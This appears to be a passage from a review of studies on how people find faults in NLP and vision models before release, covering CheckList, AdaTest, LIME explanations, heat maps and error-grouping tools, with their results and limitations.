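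In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied CheckList to an offensive-content detector built at Microsoft. The detector used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and was trained on 481,000 examples. Its F1 score on 10,000 held-out texts was 79.94. On template sentences, its failure rate ranged from 6% for requests about dangerous subjects, such as making drugs, to 59% for offensive sentences with two typing errors. It missed 47% of offensive remarks about individuals and 23% of those about groups.

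The contrast with the F1 score makes the detector look worse than it should, because Bhatt and colleagues had asked for offensive sentences, so a failure was usually a missed offensive sentence. The held-out results already showed that the detector missed about 20% of offensive texts. Five annotators wrote templates independently from the same guidelines, and the detector's average failure rates on their sets were 20%, 26%, 28%, 34% and 38%. The lowest rate is no worse than the held-out figure. The templates were most useful for showing where the misses were concentrated, particularly in misspelt text.

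Bhatt and colleagues also retrained the detector on sentences from the first annotator's templates. Its average failure rate on the remaining sentences from those templates fell from 38% to 4%. The improvement carried over to the other four annotators' sets, where failure rates fell from 20–34% to 6–19%. The detector's held-out F1 score hardly changed, at 79.75, and so did not reflect these gains.

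### Faults that a careful team had missed

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, which were research models, Microsoft's sentiment classifier was a product with many customers. Its developers tested it on public benchmarks and on their own collections of cases, including one for negation, and added new cases whenever they or a customer found a bug. Ribeiro and colleagues invited them to a CheckList session of about five hours to see whether the method would add anything to this testing.

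The researchers explained CheckList but did not show the team the tests they had already written for the product. The team thought of about 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. Some covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou", where the words run together. Others covered implied criticism, as in "I wish it was good", or complaints about the lack of something a customer would expect, such as air conditioning. The team reported finding many previously unknown bugs, planned to fix them in the next version, and asked for access to the software.

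The account doesn't give the number of bugs or their severity, and there was no comparison session. A team that sets aside five hours to think about its model's weaknesses will probably find some without any tool. But in CheckList's 18-person experiment, people without the list found fewer bugs in the same time, so the extra time is unlikely to be the only reason the team found bugs.

The researchers' own tests of the product are more convincing. Although the team had a benchmark for negation, its classifier failed every case like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Google's classifier failed 90.4% of these cases and Amazon's failed all of them. All three companies regularly tested their products but had missed this simple fault. The objection to some of the BERT results doesn't apply here, because the tests accepted either "positive" or "neutral" and all three products could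 answer "neutral".

CheckList also missed faults. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that in its tests, Microsoft's classifier failed on 4% of a set that included clearly positive sentences and on 0% of negated positive ones, but people using AdaTest later found many failures on the same topics. The classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. It labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but changed its answer to positive when the writer added that they could surely find a better place.

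These discoveries show that a 0% failure rate on one template is poor grounds for concluding that a classifier handles the whole topic, though they don't prove that the earlier rates were wrong, since AdaTest searches for failures. In CheckList's own results, the same classifier failed 98.4% of cases when neutral words came between the negation and the positive word.

Ribeiro and Lundberg's best evidence from a product team concerns a model that identifies tasks, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow", in emails and meeting notes. The team had already looked for bugs with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples. After a five-minute demonstration of AdaTest, two members used it for an hour and found many bugs they had not known about. The model had trouble with sentences such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". It also still made mistakes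 the team thought they had fixed, such as treating "John will wait for the decision" as a task. The team had learned from CheckList how to test whether changing a name altered the prediction, but they had not thought of replacing "Karen" with "I".

One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest. To compare this with the team's earlier work, the researchers labelled two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training. These are the F1 scores:

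| Model | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding examples | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest's examples | 77.3 | 76.5 |

This trial avoids several weaknesses of the CheckList session. The team had already tried the same job using the same model for suggestions, and the researchers measured the result on new data instead of relying on the team's impressions. If AdaTest had found only failures specific to artificial sentences, fixing them would probably not have raised the scores on both datasets by more than 10 points over the team's earlier attempt. But the trial involved only one team, and the person doing the repairs had already learned from the earlier attempt.

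In the other trial, a team responsible for a model that matches text to videos used AdaTest for one short session, after several outside reviews of the model. The team found gender bias and related problems it hadn't known about, and passed them on to the people working on repairs. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't report how many problems there were or how serious they were. The bilingual speaker who tested translations for them also used AdaTest and a simpler interface to look for errors in a commercial system that picks out people's names. The speaker found 16 errors with AdaTest, including names of organisations and animals that the system mistook for people, and none with the simpler interface.

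In a study by Bhatt and colleagues, even expert annotators needed about an hour to write five to seven CheckList templates, and between half a day and two days for a full set of 18 to 25. They found it hard to start from nothing and to tell which templates were useful, because they could not see the model's answers as they worked. They also had to decide what counted as offensive, which people disagree about. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a team can always write more templates, so if a round of testing finds no bugs, nobody knows how many more rounds the team would need before it could call the model bug-free.

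Some problems appear only when people use a feature repeatedly, so testing the model alone can't reveal them. In *HINT*, Chen, Schnabel and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers try two features of an email program. One pointed out messages that mentioned an event, and the other ranked search results. Each worker completed two sessions without the feature and four with it. The researchers controlled the feature's accuracy and analysed data from 313 people.

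People relied on the event detector less when it became less accurate halfway through, but they did not rely on it correspondingly more when its precision and recall rose from 50% to 80%. One participant said they ignored it because it had been wrong so often. A developer could therefore improve a detector's held-out accuracy considerably and see little benefit among users who had already given up on it. But Chen and colleagues planned the changes in accuracy, so the experiment shows that their method can detect such effects, not that it finds faults a team doesn't know about.

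### Judging which model will do worse

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which one will work better on inputs outside the test set. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people could make this choice with the help of LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction. LIME repeatedly removes words from a text, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. The reviewer sees the words with the largest weights.

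They also needed to decide which texts to show. If every explanation featured the same few words, the reviewer would learn little from reading more of them. Their method gives each word j an importance

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of text i. It then looks for a set V, containing no more texts than the reviewer has time to read, that maximises

c(V) = the sum of I_j over all words that appear in at least one explanation in V

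Suppose a classifier sorts messages about religion. The explanations of texts A and B both contain "God" and "church", and the explanation of text C contains "God" and "Host", a word from the message's technical header. If every weight is 1, "God" has an importance of √3, "church" √2 and "Host" 1. Showing A and B scores 3.15, and showing A and C scores 4.15. The reviewer would therefore see text C and might notice that the classifier relies on a word that has nothing to do with religion.

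The classifiers in the experiment had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Both used a support vector machine, an older and much simpler method than a language model. One had learned from the original messages, including headers and authors' names. For the other, the researchers had removed many of these misleading clues from the training data. They tested both on held-out messages and on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects:

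| Training data | Held-out messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| With misleading clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher held-out accuracy did worse on the web pages. The researchers asked crowd workers who knew a little about religion, but were not experts in machine learning, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for up to six texts, with up to six words in each explanation. The test had four versions, with 100 people in each, combining two ways of explaining predictions with two ways of choosing texts. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and texts chosen to cover the most important words.

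This result is striking, but it comes from a single pair of classifiers whose main difference was a fault the researchers already knew about. We can learn a lot from four hundred answers about how people judge that pair, but little about how they would judge another. The study also had no group that saw the texts and predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

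The researchers also simulated reviewers choosing between many more pairs of classifiers. The two classifiers in each pair had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, but their accuracy on test data differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated reviewers often chose the better classifier using LIME's explanations. This result depended on the assumption that a reviewer recognises every misleading clue on sight, which is reasonable for "Host" in a message about God but less so for a word that could plausibly matter.

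In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the background as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The explanations helped the students work out what was wrong, but the drop in trust is harder to interpret. The students did not also judge a sound classifier, so the explanations might have made them more suspicious of any model.

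Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included a sound model and obtained less encouraging results. They asked 54 people to imagine that they were testing image classifiers for a company that sells them. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds, and heat maps marking the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models, with three kinds of heat map:

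| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because of its predictions, not the heat maps. They were much less certain about the model that relied on the background. Most noticed that the heat maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. When the heat maps came from Integrated Gradients, participants gave it the same median rating as the sound model.

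A model that relies on the background can still name the right breed if the backgrounds resemble those in its training data. In that case, neither held-out accuracy nor the predictions a reviewer sees reveal the fault. People may need explanations most for this kind of fault, but the explanations in this experiment often failed to persuade them.

The religion experiment may have been easier because people compared two classifiers side by side instead of rating one on its own, and because the irrelevant words were easy to recognise. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often help people confirm a shortcut they already suspect, but don't seem to reliably reveal one they don't expect. This may be another reason for the mixed results.

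*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations helped people check legal claims against confidentiality agreements. Participants could see the prediction and confidence of Flan-T5, a language model from 2022. Adding highlighted passages or the training examples that had most influenced the prediction did not improve their decisions. This is only indirect evidence about pre-release review, since participants were judging claims rather than deciding whether the model was good enough to release.

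### Checking whether reviewers' theories are correct

A reviewer can also predict where a single model will fail. Some tools automatically group a model's errors so that the reviewer can look for what the errors in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them to describe the kind of image on which the model did badly. One description was "broccoli on pizza". For comparison, some groups were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know where each group came from.

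The researchers then checked each description on a new sample of matching images from the same dataset. They counted a description as correct if

(accuracy on all images of the object) − (accuracy on images that fit the description) > 20 percentage points

By this standard, 35% of the descriptions were correct for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The study left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found too few matching images. Some of the omitted descriptions may have been of rare kinds of image on which the model did particularly badly.

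The students found the groups from both tools equally easy to describe, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average. A good fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools.

The tools can mislead people because they pick out errors. Suppose the complaint classifier receives 1,000 messages about heaters and gets 50 wrong, the same 5% as for every other subject. A tool might put 20 of those errors in one group. A reviewer who sees the group will naturally conclude that the classifier has trouble with heaters, because every example is a misclassified message about heaters. The reviewer could correct this mistake by also looking at the 950 messages the classifier got right.

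People also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Three students looked at each group. All three described the same problem for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A team could test the different descriptions as competing theories, but it would be risky to delay a release or collect new training data based on one reviewer's unchecked theory. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should let reviewers test a theory immediately and show them examples that contradict it.

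### Objections to these studies

Developers have an interest in showing that their tools work, and LIME, CheckList and AdaTest share an author, Marco Tulio Ribeiro. However, anyone can run the published CheckList tests, and the AdaTest paper reports that CheckList had missed failures. Bhatt and colleagues, who did not develop CheckList, also found it useful, although they too worked at Microsoft. Johnson and colleagues' study reported better results for the rival tool than for PlaneSpot, even though one of its researchers, Gregory Plumb, had earlier led the work on PlaneSpot. Still, the most favourable evidence comes from the tools' developers. Adebayo and colleagues and Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, who were not introducing a new method, found less benefit, perhaps partly because they studied explanations rather than tools for writing tests.

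Many of the samples are also small. A few valid failures are enough to prove that a fault exists, even if few people looked for it, but measuring how much a tool helps requires many reviewers. Testing whether reviewers can choose the better model also requires many pairs of models. If reviewers chose correctly for 75% of pairs, a study would need about 30 pairs to show reliably that they did better than chance. The religion experiment had 400 participants but compared only one pair of models.

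Critics can fairly object that template sentences differ from what users write. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that CheckList should complement ordinary benchmarks and that many of its tests edit real messages. When they added a random link or username to real tweets about airlines, Amazon's classifier changed its prediction in 24.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 7.4%. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of predictions, depending on the model. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this instability because it is measured on only one version of each message. But these rates are far below the 85% to 100% failure rates that some models reached on template sentences, so templates can show that a fault exists while greatly exaggerating how often users would encounter it.

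A developer also can't decide what to do from a count of failures alone. Microsoft's classifier was already on sale when it failed every case in one of the negation tests, and the team planned repairs for the next version. That may have been sensible if customers rarely wrote such sentences. AdaTest's controlled experiments measured failures found per minute, and Weaver's found no difference in that rate. Neither tool's experiments measured whether using it led to a better release decision.

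Chen and colleagues came closer by asking 13 practitioners to make hypothetical decisions about the email features, using reports on the crowd tests. The reports made some of them think harder about whether a feature was worth having. One hesitated to release a feature because fewer than 40% of the crowd workers preferred to have it. Another questioned paying for a more accurate system when users showed no clear preference for it. Nine of the 13 said they would use the method in their own work. The features were prototypes, so nobody could check whether the practitioners had made the right decisions.

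The models in these studies date from 2022 or earlier, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to 2026 models. None of the studies compared reviewers' judgments with failures after a release. The religion experiment used a collection of web pages to stand in for the real world, while Johnson and colleagues used more images from the same dataset. OpenAI has checked forecasts against later use, but those forecasts came from automated graders. The testers who felt the April 2025 GPT-4o update was slightly off were right to be concerned, but a single case can't show how often such concerns are justified.
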